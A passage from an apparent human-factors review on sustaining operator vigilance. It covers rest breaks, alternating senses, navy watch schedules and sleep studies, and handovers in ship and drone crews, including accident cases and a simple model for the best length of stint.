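Helton and Russell rely heavily on the ranking of the five activities. Their theory allowed two of the 120 possible orders, and the results matched one for sensitivity and the other for response time. The probability of a match by luck is 1 in 60 for each measure. But it is unsurprising that uninterrupted work came last, and anyone who expects depletion would put rest first. With those two places fixed, only six orders remain, and two of them fit the theory, so the probability of a match by luck rises to 1 in 3. The evidence that rest is better than uninterrupted work is strong, but the evidence for the ranking of the three tasks in between is weak. Helton and Russell acknowledge that the tasks may have differed in difficulty as well as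 in kind.

The benefit of rest is hard to reconcile with the view that performance declines because monitoring is too dull. Watching a countdown on a screen is surely duller than playing a memory game, yet it restored performance more. Helton and Russell concede that the resting students may have entertained themselves by daydreaming, but doubt that this explains the differences between the other tasks.

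However, the oval task is fast and difficult, and sensitivity tends to fall in such work. On a slow watch, more of the decline probably comes from growing reluctance to report. The psychologist Donald Broadbent told a symposium in 1961 that he strongly suspected recovery after a rest was a change in people's criterion for reporting, not in their sensitivity. Bergum and Lehr give no false-alarm figures for their rest experiments, so the trainees' results can't show whether sensitivity or willingness to report recovered.

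Helton and Russell's sessions were also very short, with the longer one lasting about seven minutes. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and declines over an hour are the same phenomenon. Tasks that differed little after a two-minute interruption might differ more after half an hour, or a small advantage might disappear.

### Switching between eye and ear

An operator can also keep monitoring but switch to a different sense. Gruber (1963), in *Sensory Alternation and Performance in a Vigilance Task*, tested this for the US Air Force with eight boys aged 16 to 18. Each boy did four two-hour sessions on different days. In the visual session, he watched a faint horizontal line on an oscilloscope while visual noise swept across the screen, much as on a radar set. In the listening session, he heard a faint tone against a background hiss. The signal was a tenth-of-a-second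 break in the line or tone, which occurred 20 times an hour. In the alternating session, he listened for half an hour, watched for half an hour, then repeated both. In the remaining session, the line and tone broke off at the same time.

Gruber set the line and the tone close to the faintest level each boy could detect, so that neither task would be much easier than the other. He paid ten cents for each signal detected and deducted ten cents for a miss and five for a false report.

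| Session | Signals detected (per cent) | False reports by all eight boys |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 70.9 | 51 |
| Listening only | 67.2 | 78 |
| Alternating every 30 minutes | 84.4 | 39 |
| Both senses at once | 81.9 | 12 |

The boys found about 34 of the 40 signals in a session when they alternated between watching and listening, compared with 27 or 28 when they did only one. Detection tended to fall over the two hours with watching or listening alone, but it rose above its starting level with alternation. False reports were no more common than in the single-sense sessions, so the improvement did not come from reporting more freely. The boys seem to have become better at telling signals from noise, or at least to have spent more of the time paying attention.

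Gruber had expected alternating between senses to help because, on one theory, attention shifts towards a sense that has had little recent use. The boys did about as well when they alternated as when they both saw and heard every signal, although the latter gave them twice as much to respond to. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that people simply need more stimulation. The main advantage of using both senses at once was that the boys made few false reports, presumably because a boy who thought he had heard a break could check it against the line.

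The boys' responses slowed about as much when they alternated between watching and listening as when they only watched. Their typical response time rose from 0.70 to 0.78 seconds over the alternating session. Five of the eight detected more signals when alternating than with either sense alone, and two only equalled their better sense. The last boy detected 90 per cent of signals by eye, 45 per cent by ear and 80 per cent when alternating. A crew would need to test each operator's sight and hearing on the real task before rotating people this way.

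It isn't obvious why this change helped so much when the letter O task helped so little. The boys in Gruber's alternating session never stopped monitoring, and the signal was always a short gap in something continuous. The most likely reason is that their eyes, or whatever part of attention goes with looking, rested for half an hour, whereas Helton and Russell's participants looked at a screen for the whole session. But Gruber's sample was tiny, and his half-hour periods were much longer than Helton and Russell's interruptions, so either could explain part of the contrast.

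### Where the operator goes next

Switching from one screen to a similar one probably brings less recovery than leaving the screens. The letter O groups are the closest test of this, and they recovered less than the groups that rested. A drone crew member who hands over one video feed and picks up another is in a similar or worse position, because both feeds require much the same kind of looking. A crew that counts this switch as relief may expect a recovery that doesn't happen.

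See is more optimistic that other work can serve as a break, and holds that switching to another task about every 30 minutes is enough. See also proposes exploring whether sentries could alternate between a guard tower and an alarm display. Helton and Russell's evidence suggests that this would be a weak form of relief, because both jobs involve waiting for rare events. It may still be better than staying in the tower, since scanning a fence outdoors makes different demands from watching a panel indoors.

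A duty that involves talking would probably be a better choice. The wartime four-man radar crews rotated through telephoning and plotting. Telephoning rests the eyes and requires little memory for locations, whereas plotting requires the operator to look and keep track of locations. In the larger of Helton and Russell's experiments, average sensitivity fell after only two of the interruptions, remembering dot positions and more ovals. A radar operator might therefore recover better at the telephone than at the plotting table, though none of these experiments compared the two jobs. For a sonar operator, Gruber's results suggest alternating between headphones and the visual display, provided that both present the same contacts.

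Most of this evidence comes from beginners (National Guard trainees, schoolboys and students). None of their sessions lasted much more than two and a half hours, so the experiments can't show whether a ten-minute break still works at the end of a six-hour watch. Breaks may also help trained people less. The submarine sonar operators' performance did not decline over 129 minutes, so they would have gained little from a break in that session.

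The air traffic controllers, among the few experienced operators in this research, did better with 20-minute turns than with hour-long ones, even though their total rest was the same. A crew with a fixed amount of relief should therefore spread it over many short breaks, as long as each change of operator is quick.

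## Watch schedules and sleep

Breaks from the display cannot make up for lost sleep. How much sleep a crew can get depends largely on its watchbill.

### Sections and the clock

Navies divide the people qualified for a post into *sections*, which take turns on watch. The table shows example watches for one section over three days on each of three common schedules.

| Schedule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
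|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 | 00:00–03:00, 12:00–15:00 | 00:00–03:00, 12:00–15:00 | 00:00–03:00, 12:00–15:00 |
| 6/6 | 00:00–06:00, 12:00–18:00 | 00:00–06:00, 12:00–18:00 | 00:00–06:00, 12:00–18:00 |
| 5/10 | 02:00–07:00, 17:00–22:00 | 07:00–12:00, 22:00–02:00 | 12:00–17:00 |

Twenty-four hours do not divide evenly into five-hour watches, so this version of 5/10 has four five-hour watches and one four-hour watch each day. The schedule repeats every three days. If every watch lasted exactly five hours, it would take five days to repeat.

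Sailors on 3/9 and 6/6 stand watch at the same hours every day, so they can go to bed at the same time each night. On 5/10, each watch comes about five hours later than it did the day before, so bedtime moves too. In the example, a sailor can go to bed after 22:00 on the first day, but has to stay up until 02:00 on the second night. On the third evening, the sailor can go to bed early but has to get up before 02:00. Maintenance, training and drills take up part of the long gaps between daytime watches, which leaves less time for sleep. The US Navy's planning standard assumes 81 hours of duty a week at sea, of which 56 are spent on watch.

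If k sections take turns standing watches of w hours, each sailor is on watch for an average of 24/k hours a day and starts a new watch every k × w hours. Watch times are the same every day only if 24 is a multiple of k × w.

| Schedule | Sections | Hours between the starts of watches | Average watch per day (hours) | Time of watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/6 | 2 | 12 | 12 | Fixed |
| 4/8 | 3 | 12 | 8 | Fixed |
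| 5/10 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 5 or 6 hours later each day |
| 6/12 | 3 | 18 | 8 | 6 hours earlier each day |
| 8/16 | 3 | 24 | 8 | Fixed |
| 3/9 | 4 | 12 | 6 | Fixed |
| 5/15 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 4 hours earlier each day |

The number of qualified people determines which schedules in this table a ship can use. Ten posts need 20 people for two sections, 30 for three and 40 for four. A ship with 30 qualified people cannot run 3/9 at all ten posts, but it can choose between 4/8 and 5/10, which both average eight hours of watch a day. The US Naval Postgraduate School recommends 3/9 whenever possible, according to Navy Times' *Navy experts call for more sleep for ship crews* (2015). A ship with too few people for that can still keep fixed hours by choosing 4/8. The 5/10 schedule presumably appeals because it allows longer breaks between watches and shares out the unpleasant night hours.

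### Twice the people for half an hour's sleep

Much of the evidence from surface ships comes from Nita Shattuck's research group at the Naval Postgraduate School. Shattuck and Matsangas (2014), in *Work and Rest Patterns and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance of Crewmembers*, compared two schedules on USS Jason Dunham, a destroyer operating near the Persian Gulf in late 2012: three hours on watch and nine off (3/9), and six on and six off (6/6). The comparison covered 41 sailors on 3/9 and 11 on 6/6, out of 122 who volunteered. They wore wrist devices that estimate sleep from movement, and logged their activity for each half-hour. The researchers also asked them to take a three-minute reaction test before and after each watch, pressing a button whenever the word "PUSH" appeared.

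| Measure | 3/9 | 6/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep per day (hours) | 6.46 | 5.89 |
| Sleep per day, leaving out naps on watch (hours) | 6.43 | 5.66 |
| Sailors who napped on watch | 10 of 41 | 5 of 11 |
| Average reaction time (milliseconds) | 323 | 372 |
| Reactions of half a second or more (per cent) | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Time on watch per week (hours) | 48.7 | 90.0 |
| All duty per week (hours) | 85.4 | 105 |

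Sailors on 3/9 (three hours on watch, nine off) slept about 34 minutes more a day than those on 6/6 (six on, six off), and more of their sleep came at night. Naps on watch may matter more for monitoring than the extra sleep, since a sleeping operator detects nothing. Most of the naps on 6/6 came during the watch from midnight to 06:00. None of the sailors recorded a nap on watch in their logs, so a captain relying on the crew's reports would not have known about them.

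The difference in average reaction time could easily have arisen by chance. Only 27 sailors on 3/9 and 10 on 6/6 wore a device that could run the test, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one. On most measures, sailors on 6/6 did differ more from one another than sailors on 3/9. Shattuck and Matsangas interpret this as a sign of fluctuating attention, but they compared the sailors' averages, so a few very slow people could have produced the same result.

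*A comparison of sleep and performance of sailors* (Young, 2013) reported a larger difference of about an hour, apparently from the same deployment. Sailors on 3/9 slept 391 minutes a night and those on 6/6 slept 330. Young also found that sailors on 6/6 responded significantly more slowly. Both analyses favour 3/9, but their disagreement suggests that the size of its advantage depends on how the researchers processed the data. The later report's half-hour figure seems safer, because that report counts naps on watch and explains in detail how it handled gaps in the recordings.

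Either figure is small for a schedule that needs twice as many people. Sailors on 3/9 stood 41 fewer hours of watch a week than those on 6/6, but other duties took up about half of that time, so their total duty was only 20 hours shorter. They spent about 12 of those 20 hours on personal time and only about four on sleep. Shattuck and Matsangas suggested that tired sailors did not sleep more because people who live in a crowded ship for months also need time for company and privacy. Changing the watchbill without changing the rest of the working day will probably bring only a modest gain.

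Sleep differed as much between watch times within the 3/9 schedule as it did between the 3/9 and 6/6 schedules. Sailors on 3/9 whose watches fell between midnight and 06:00 and between noon and 18:00 slept 6.82 hours a day. Those who stood watch at other times slept 6.24 hours, or 35 minutes less.

The sailors were not randomly assigned to schedules. Everyone on 6/6 worked in the Operations department, while the sailors on 3/9 came from several departments. Some of the differences may therefore come from the sailors' jobs rather than their schedules, and with 11 people on 6/6, the two effects cannot be separated.

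### Seven hours at the wrong times

In June 2014 the same group studied 77 sailors on 5/10 in the reactor department of the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz, whose commanding officer had asked for an assessment of the crew's fatigue. *Sleep Patterns, Mood, Psychomotor Vigilance Performance, and Command Resilience of Watchstanders* (Shattuck, Matsangas and Powley, 2015) reports that the sailors slept about seven hours a day, more than either group on the destroyer, yet they complained of excessive fatigue and their mood worsened over the voyage. Their reactions were 21.4 per cent slower than those of sailors on 3/9 in an earlier study, and they had 71.5 per cent more lapses and false starts. They performed about as poorly as sailors on 6/6.

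Sailors went long periods without proper sleep, which the daily average did not show. In a typical three-day cycle, a sailor slept for four hours before getting up for a watch, then stayed up for 22 hours, slept, and stayed up for another 20. Naps only partly made up for these long periods. The result suggests that a schedule can provide enough total sleep and still leave operators slow because they sleep at irregular hours.

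But the comparison was between different ships and different jobs, and the study itself may have changed conditions on the Nimitz. About a third of the sailors said their workload was lighter than usual, and some thought their superiors had eased the routine because researchers were aboard. If so, sailors on 5/10 may normally sleep less than seven hours and perform worse than these did.

A laboratory can remove most of these differences. In *Sleep and performance in simulated Navy watch schedules*, Skornyakov, Shattuck and colleagues (2017) put 15 healthy men through simulated sections of 3/9 or 5/15 for six days. The two schedules require the same number of people and the same daily hours on watch, but on 5/15 the watches move four hours earlier each day. The men had an average of 6.5 hours a day available for sleep and slept 5.6. Sleep did not differ significantly between the sections.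 Reactions worsened over the six days and tended to be more variable on 5/15. This supports fixed hours, but only weakly, because the group was small and the difference in variability was only a tendency.

Yokeley's 2012 master's thesis, which Shattuck and Matsangas describe, offers similar evidence. When the same destroyer crew worked both schedules, their reaction times were steadier on 3/9, but the difference in sleep was not statistically clear.

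How sleepy the men in the laboratory felt did not accurately reflect how badly they did on the test. A supervisor who asks operators whether they are fit to continue may therefore get an honest but wrong answer, which is a reason to plan sleep in advance.

### From reaction times to detections

None of these studies counted missed contacts. The reaction test requires a response every few seconds, and the sailor knows that "PUSH" is about to appear, whereas an operator may wait several patrols for a submarine. The test also lasts only three minutes, which is too short to show how anyone would perform after half an hour at a display. Researchers use it because it is sensitive to lost sleep, but it cannot show how many more contacts a crew on 3/9 would find.

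*Effects of Three Watchstanding Schedules on Submariner Physiology, Performance and Mood* (Miller, Dyche and colleagues, 2003) reviews British experiments from the late 1960s, in which Colquhoun's group had men do a signal-detection task on simulated watches for 12 days. Twelve men stood four-hour watches that rotated around the clock. They detected the most signals when their body temperature was high and the fewest when it was low. Detection varied by 13 per cent between the best and worst times, and response times varied by 8 per cent. Body temperature follows the *circadian rhythm*, the body's daily cycle, and is normally lowest in the early morning.

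The number of false alarms did not change significantly, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that the men's ability to perceive signals really changed. That inference is weaker if false alarms were rare, as they are in most vigilance experiments. Either way, the loss from watching at the wrong point in the daily cycle was roughly as large as the average decline within a stint, so a navy has reason to deal with both.

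Another 16 men stood watch at the same hours every day, just after midnight and in the early afternoon. Over the first five days, their daily cycle of body temperature and detection shifted to suit those hours. Fixed watches thus have an advantage over rotating ones, because the body can adapt to an awkward schedule if the hours stay the same.

### Submarines and the 18-hour day

The sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman and Jackson had already tested those fixed watch hours in 1950 and found much less adaptation. Colquhoun attributed the difference to sleep. The men in the later experiment slept once, from 04:30 to 11:30, whereas Kleitman's slept from 04:00 to 08:00 and again after the afternoon watch. Skornyakov and colleagues found that splitting sleep did not reduce total sleep, but the older comparison suggests that a single long sleep helps the body clock shift. A crew on fixed night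 watches may lose that benefit if someone wakes them at 08:00 for cleaning or drills.

In the 1960s, US submarines adopted a schedule of six hours on watch and 12 off, which made each "day" 18 hours long. The human body clock can adjust only to days of about 23 to 27 hours, so it cannot follow this schedule. With no daylight to correct them, some submariners' body clocks ran on a cycle of about 24.5 hours. A clock on that cycle falls half an hour further behind each day and is 12 hours off after 24 days. Watches came six hours earlier each day, so some always fell at the low point of the body clock's cycle. Submariners averaged about seven hours of sleep per 24 hours, about as much as the sailors on the Nimitz.

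Miller and colleagues compared three watch schedules in a laboratory cut off from daylight and other outside time cues. Nine submariners lived there for eight days on each schedule, averaging eight hours on watch per 24. One was the 18-hour schedule. Another was the traditional fixed 4/8, with watches starting at midnight and noon. The third was a compressed schedule of six-hour watches that repeated every 72 hours and ended with 24 hours off.

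The men got more good-quality sleep on the compressed schedule than on either of the others. On 4/8 their body clocks adjusted quickly, but they reported more fatigue and needed recovery sleep afterwards. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that performance would be worst on the 18-hour schedule. All nine men did the compressed schedule first, 4/8 second and the 18-hour schedule last, so extra practice at the tests may have concealed some harm from the 18-hour day. Six days may also have been too short for the harm to appear.

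Miller and colleagues recommended sea trials of several schedules, including fixed eight-hour watches. The US submarine force began moving its boats to a 24-hour day in the mid-2010s, usually with eight hours on watch and 16 off. Both this schedule and the earlier 18-hour day use three sections, so the change required no extra people. However, each watch became two hours longer, which increases the need for rotation at the sonar display.

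Canada's submarines had only two sections and used 6/6. A 2010 Canadian study, which Shattuck and Matsangas summarise, compared this with other schedules using software that predicts performance from sleep. The software predicted better performance on another two-section schedule, with eight hours on, four off, four on and eight off, presumably because the eight-hour break is long enough for a proper sleep. Crews too small for three sections could therefore try this schedule instead of 6/6, though a prediction is weaker evidence than a trial at sea.

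### US Navy policy since 2017

For a long time the US Navy limited the hours of its aircrews much more strictly than those of its ships' crews. Shattuck and Matsangas describe a culture of sleep deprivation that lasts throughout a military career in *Comparing the work and rest hours of United States Navy Sailors*. The Naval Postgraduate School was already recommending the 3/9 watch schedule (three hours on, nine off) before 2017, but captains were free to ignore the advice.

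In the summer of 2017 the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships. According to Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea*, earlier accidents had produced little appetite for change, even after studies had linked sleep to performance. After the collisions, the surface fleet issued a fatigue policy in late 2017 and revised it in 2020. In a 2018 paper, Thomas Rowden, who commanded the surface force, directed all ships to plan their routines around circadian rhythms. Task & Purpose, a military news site, dates the switch to January 2018. About 18 months later, officers of the destroyer USS Gravely gave the site a favourable account of it, but they had carried out the order themselves and so were not the most independent judges of whether it worked.

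Ships can follow the policy with schedules other than 3/9. The Naval Postgraduate School describes a schedule on the destroyer USS Stockdale of three hours on, three off, three on and 15 off. Sailors stand watch for six hours a day, as they do on 3/9, but both watches fall within one nine-hour block, which leaves time for other work and a full sleep. They sleep at the same hours every day, and the ship still needs only four sections.

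It is harder to establish how many ships comply. The navy has recently focused on measuring sleep. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that sailors on four warships, including the Jason Dunham, were to wear sleep-tracking rings and answer questionnaires about their watch and work schedules. The project is part of a study of more than 1,000 service members. The Alaska Veterans Museum describes another system, which was tried on the destroyer USS Shoup in June 2024. It uses data from rings and wristwatches to recommend a schedule for each sailor and flag those at high risk of fatigue.

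These projects could eventually provide better evidence than an audit of watchbills. Sailors on the recommended 3/9 schedule on the Jason Dunham still slept an hour and a half less than the eight hours in the navy's planning standard, and an inspector could not have learned this from the watchbill alone.

### Drone crews on shifts

Drone crews can change shifts while the aircraft stays in the air. In 2005 the US Department of Defense concluded that crew duty periods were "now irrelevant to aircraft endurance", because crews could change as often as human attention required. However, shift work was still hard on the crews.

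*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) studied 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada who were flying MQ-1 Predators, armed surveillance drones, over Afghanistan and Iraq. They had kept up a wartime pace for more than three years. Their mood, alertness, reasoning and piloting declined during day, evening and night shifts on every rotation schedule, though the effects tended to be worse when crews changed shifts rapidly. The declines were smallest on evening shifts. Nearly 55 per cent of the participants may have met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, in which working hours cause persistent insomnia or sleepiness.

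Day shifts had worse effects than evening shifts, so night work cannot be the whole explanation. Early starts may have cut the day crews' sleep short. Boredom may also have contributed, since crews rated their work as at least moderately boring and those who were more bored responded more slowly. Tvaryanas and colleagues also found limits on flying hours a poor safeguard, which makes sense if much of the fatigue comes from when people work and sleep. None of the crews worked permanently fixed shifts, so the study cannot show how much a stable schedule would help.

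A 1998 simulation by Barnes and Matz, which Tvaryanas and colleagues describe, compared Army drone operators on flights of eight to ten hours with operators on three-hour flights. At night, operators on the long flights detected and recognised fewer targets and reacted more slowly. Those on the three-hour flights did no worse at night than by day. Unlike the ship studies, this one measured target detection, and it suggests that short watches protect performance at night. This is encouraging for 3/9, which also uses three-hour watches, although the operators were in a simulator and had not spent weeks at sea.

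### Short stints within a watch

A three-hour watch is six times as long as the half-hour limit for a quiet radar display. Sailors who work three hours on and nine off (3/9) may arrive better rested than those who work six on and six off (6/6), but if one sailor watches the screen for all three hours, detection will probably decline within the first hour. A watchbill can reduce sleepiness, but preventing the decline within a stint requires someone else in the same section who can take over the display.

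The two remedies multiply the number of people a post needs. The *staffing multiple* is the number of people on the roll needed to keep one post filled around the clock. It equals k × r, where k is the number of sections and r is the number of people in each section who take turns at the display. On a 3/9 schedule, the multiple is four with one operator per section and eight with two who alternate every half-hour. If the operator away from the display does a job that the ship has to fill anyway, as in the wartime radar crews, the display still adds only four people to the roll.

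If eight trained operators staff one display around the clock, each will spend an average of three hours a day at the screen, however the unit arranges its watches. Two sections of four allow each operator a long break between stints but keep everyone on watch for 12 hours a day, which leaves too little time for sleep. Eight sections of one keep each operator on watch for only three hours a day, but with nobody there to provide relief. Four sections of two, working three hours on and nine off, allow half-hour stints and keep each operator on watch for six hours a day. This looks like the best of the three arrangements.

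Shorter watches also mean more handovers. A post is handed over eight times a day on 3/9, five times on 5/10 and four times on 6/6, and each handover is a chance to lose track of a contact. Navy Times reported the Naval Postgraduate School's view that sharper, better-rested sailors were worth the extra turnovers. That is probably right for a post that takes a minute to hand over. A sonar team that needs a quarter of an hour to explain the situation would spend two hours a day on handovers with 3/9, twice as long as with 6/6. It might do better with the Stockdale's single block of duty, or with eight-hour watches and frequent rotation inside them.

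## Handing over the watch

In a *handover*, one person passes a post, and knowledge of the current situation, to the next. How short a unit should make its stints and watches depends partly on how much is lost at each handover.

### What the newcomer needs to know

A sonar operator taking over a watch needs to know the settings, such as which filters are on, and the current contacts, including each one's bearing and recent movement. Most of this is on the display or in the log, but what the outgoing operator has ruled out or expects is often only in their head. For example, they may have worked out that a faint noise to the north is a fishing boat and know that a ferry is due in half an hour. If they don't mention this, the new operator has to identify the fishing boat again and may mistake the ferry for something else.

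An officer taking over the watch can also inherit a mistake. In November 2018 the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided at night with the tanker Sola TS. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the frigate's bridge watch had changed about 20 minutes earlier, and that the outgoing officer explained the traffic during the handover. The crew was tracking three northbound vessels on radar. Defense News' *Safety report slams the Norwegian Navy for training safety shortfalls* (2019) quotes the official report on another object, the Sola TS, which both officers could see at an oil terminal and on the radar display. They discussed what it might be but did not identify it. Both thought it was stationary, but the tanker was about to leave.

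The crew still believed this at about 04:00, when they said they could not turn to starboard without hitting the lit object. They also thought they were talking to one of the three vessels on their radar, according to Offshore Energy's *Helge Ingstad's Crew Members Were Unaware Sola TS Was a Moving Object*. The tanker's deck lights hid its navigation lights, which made the mistake easier to make. Norway's accident investigators, NSIA (2019), also point to inexperienced officers and poor teamwork on the bridge. But the handover probably helped the mistake persist, because two officers now agreed on an answer to a question that was still open. An outgoing officer who says an object is still unidentified gives the incoming officer a reason to check it.

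### A relief step by step

A US Navy training manual on the website Navy Advancement describes how to relieve a watch. The newcomer arrives early enough to learn the state of the equipment and the overall situation, and makes any inspection the commanding officer requires. The newcomer then reads the log back to his or her own last watch, noting anything unusual. On a schedule of three hours on and nine off, that means reading nine hours of entries from three other sections. The outgoing person stays at the post and remains responsible for it until the relief is complete. By custom, the newcomer then announces the relief aloud so that both people know who has the watch.

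The manual also lists 22 things that an officer taking over in port should know, from the depth of the water to the visitors on board. According to the manual, this formality is needed because experience has shown that a crew is much less able to deal with equipment failures and tactical decisions while the watch is changing.

Aviation Today (2017) gives a pilot's account of the same process in a Predator squadron. The new crew arrives 30 minutes to an hour before the shift. Everyone attends a briefing on the weather and what has changed since the previous day, and then intelligence staff brief each crew on its mission. The squadron also asks about sleep, stress and health. At the control station, the outgoing crew gives a final briefing. The sensor operator, who controls the cameras, changes places first, and the pilot follows.

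Crew members change over one at a time, so the outgoing pilot is still flying while the new sensor operator gets used to the picture. Arriving 30 to 60 minutes early adds 6 to 12 per cent to an eight-hour shift, but the incoming crew spends only part of that time beside the people it is replacing.

### Passing control between drone crews

Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, reviewed the case for moving control of a drone between operators, control stations or members of a crew. One benefit is less operator fatigue. Some drones could already fly for one to two days, and studies of shift workers had found more fatigue and poorer performance on 12-hour shifts than on shifts of eight or ten hours. Tvaryanas suggested changing operators after six to ten hours.

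The other main gain is specialisation. The US Air Force already trained some Predator crews specifically for take-off and landing. Tvaryanas proposed adding emergency teams, who would use a station with better diagnostic displays to take over a damaged drone, and specialists who would identify targets.

After a handover, the new operator is less aware of the situation for a while. Tvaryanas cites a 1959 experiment by Kidd and Kinkade, in which air traffic controllers performed markedly worse for the first five minutes after taking over. The loss was about half as large if the newcomer had first worked in parallel with the outgoing controller, or had watched and listened. This supports an overlap at the display, since a briefing in another room gives the newcomer no practice with the live picture. The early drop in performance is also an argument against the emergency teams, because they would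 take over when five poor minutes could do the most harm.

Tvaryanas also cites a study of controllers' errors on real traffic, in which errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes at a position and nearly half came within the first 30. These figures are weaker evidence that handovers cause errors than they appear. If most controllers stay at a position for about an hour, half of their errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even if handovers had no effect. Showing an effect would require the number of errors per hour worked at each stage of a stint.

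Operators seem to notice the cost of handing over. The Army drone crews in Barnes and Matz's simulation preferred long rotations because they felt they understood the tactical situation better, even though they detected fewer targets at night on the longer flights.

### Wrong settings

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a handover that went wrong before a crash in Nevada in June 2016. A launch crew passed an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, to a second crew while the aircraft was flying level at 8,500 feet. The crews had discussed the handover by telephone, but no rule required them to mention the 9,000-foot minimum altitude in a menu of preset values.

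About a minute later, while working through the handover checklist, the new crew changed a different value in that menu. The change sent all the preset values to the aircraft, which began to climb. The pilot mistook the climb for a malfunction and switched to a manual mode, which turned off the stall protection and left the nose pointing up. The pilot soon identified the real cause, but reduced power to 6 per cent and went back to the menu to correct the altitude. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground two minutes and 36 seconds after the handover.

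Both members of the new crew were qualified instructors. The investigating officer blamed the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying and for missing the stall warnings. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because comparing the preset altitudes by telephone would have taken a few seconds and prevented the surprise. The launch crew continued to monitor the aircraft after the handover but had no way to take back control.

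*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) describes a Predator crew that did the steps of a handover checklist in the wrong order. They turned off the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable, and it dived and crashed. In another case, a control station sent a damaged Shadow, a small Army drone, a command to stop its engine. A damaged antenna blocked the command, which stayed queued in the station's software. When the station took over a second Shadow, that aircraft received the command and crashed too.

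*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) also describes the case of a Hunter, another Army drone. A maintenance worker had switched off its autopilot and forgotten to turn it back on. The pilot beside the runway took off by hand and did not need the autopilot. The pilot in the control station then took over, expected the autopilot to be working and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. The US National Transportation Safety Board found a related problem behind the loss of a Predator B in Arizona. Its pilot moved from a frozen console to another without following the checklist and accidentally shut off the fuel.

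In most of these cases the new crew did not know how the system was set. Williams proposes a display that shows all the critical settings during a transfer, or linked stations in which the receiving station automatically matches the sending one. Linked stations would probably have prevented the Arizona crash. But they would also copy a wrong setting, so the Hunter's pilot would still have needed a display that showed the autopilot was off. Neither remedy deals with a mistaken belief like the one on the Helge Ingstad.

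It is hard to tell how often handovers cause accidents. Williams found such cases infrequent, but many of the military records contained only a sentence about each accident. An accident that happens around the time of a handover was also not necessarily caused by it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on another MQ-9, lost in August 2025, describes a pilot who took over so that a colleague could go to the toilet. The engine failed before the colleague came back, but the cause was a chafed wire, unrelated to the handover.

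### The best length of stint

A simple formula can balance fading attention against the cost of handovers. Suppose that detection falls by a percentage points a minute and that operators recover fully between stints. The loss grows from zero to aT over a stint of T minutes, so it averages aT/2. Suppose also that each handover costs b point-minutes, where one point-minute is a loss of one percentage point for one minute. A newcomer who detects 20 points fewer than normal for five minutes costs 100 point-minutes. The average loss is then

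L = aT/2 + b/T

Lengthening the stint slightly adds a/2 to the loss for each extra minute and saves b/T². The loss is lowest where these are equal, which gives

T = √(2b/a)

With a = 1/3 (10 points in half an hour), the best stint is about 24 minutes if b = 100 and about 49 minutes if b = 400. These values of a and b are illustrative, not measurements.

The formula assumes that detection keeps falling at the same rate, but most of the real decline seems to happen within about 35 minutes. The table compares average losses, in percentage points, under the formula and under the pattern used earlier for stint limits, a 10-point decline that levels off.

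| Length of stint | Steady decline, b = 100 | Steady decline, b = 400 | Levelling decline, b = 100 | Levelling decline, b = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.2 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 29.2 |
| 30 minutes | 8.3 | 18.3 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 hour | 11.7 | 16.7 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 hours | 20.8 | 23.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

With a levelling decline, the average loss for stints of 35 minutes or more is

L = 10 + (b − 162.5)/T

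If b is below 162.5, relief is worthwhile, and for b = 100 the best stint is about 27 minutes. If b is above 162.5, each handover does more harm than good, so the operator should stay at the display for as long as the watch allows, and the 49-minute compromise no longer applies.

The threshold rises in proportion to the decline, to about 490 for a 30-point decline. The calculation also leaves out hunger, sore eyes and sleepiness, which are reasons to relieve someone eventually. Very short stints look poor either way, because even small losses at each handover add up to a large one when handovers come every few minutes.

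An overlap can bring b below the threshold. If working side by side halved the loss from a handover from 300 point-minutes to 150, half-hour stints would become worthwhile. But a five-minute overlap at each of 24 handovers adds two hours of work to a 12-hour period. If two operators alternate, each gets 25 minutes away from the display instead of 30.

Handovers within a section should also be quicker than handovers between watches, because an operator who left the display half an hour ago needs to hear only what has changed, while someone who has been asleep needs a full briefing. A unit can therefore combine long watches with frequent rotation and need full briefings only a few times a day.

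### More vehicles

Handovers probably get harder as one person supervises more vehicles. Each vehicle has its own settings, contacts and expected movements. If the outgoing person needs a minute to explain each one, a briefing on 12 vehicles takes 12 minutes, and the first part may be out of date by the end. The newcomer also has to absorb in a few minutes what the outgoing person learned gradually. Tvaryanas cites research in which air traffic controllers' awareness of the situation fell sharply when they handled more than eight to ten aircraft, and suggests that more than 12 semi-autonomous vehicles may be too many for one operator.

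A mix of drone types should make handovers harder. With 12 identical drones on similar tasks, the outgoing person can describe the normal state once and then list the exceptions. With several types, what is normal for one may be dangerous for another, and the newcomer has to check each type against a different list. The second Shadow crashed because of a command meant for the first, and a station that controls more vehicles has more chances to make that mistake. If team members pass single vehicles to each other, each handover takes less explaining, but they have to make more of them.

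If each vehicle added 100 point-minutes to the detection lost at a handover, two vehicles would be enough to make half-hour relief a net loss on the levelling curve with a 10-point decline. The figure of 100 is a guess. In 2006 Tvaryanas found no human factors studies of drone handovers, even for a single aircraft. The research on numbers of aircraft covered controllers already at work, so it cannot show how much longer a newcomer takes to catch up with eight vehicles than with one. A unit could find out by planting test contacts in the first ten minutes after a handover and comparing detection rates for different numbers of vehicles.

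## Two people watching the same signals

A second person at the same display may catch some contacts that even a rested operator misses, but this takes as many people as relieving a single operator every half-hour. The benefit depends mainly on whether the two tend to miss the same contacts.

### How much a pair detects

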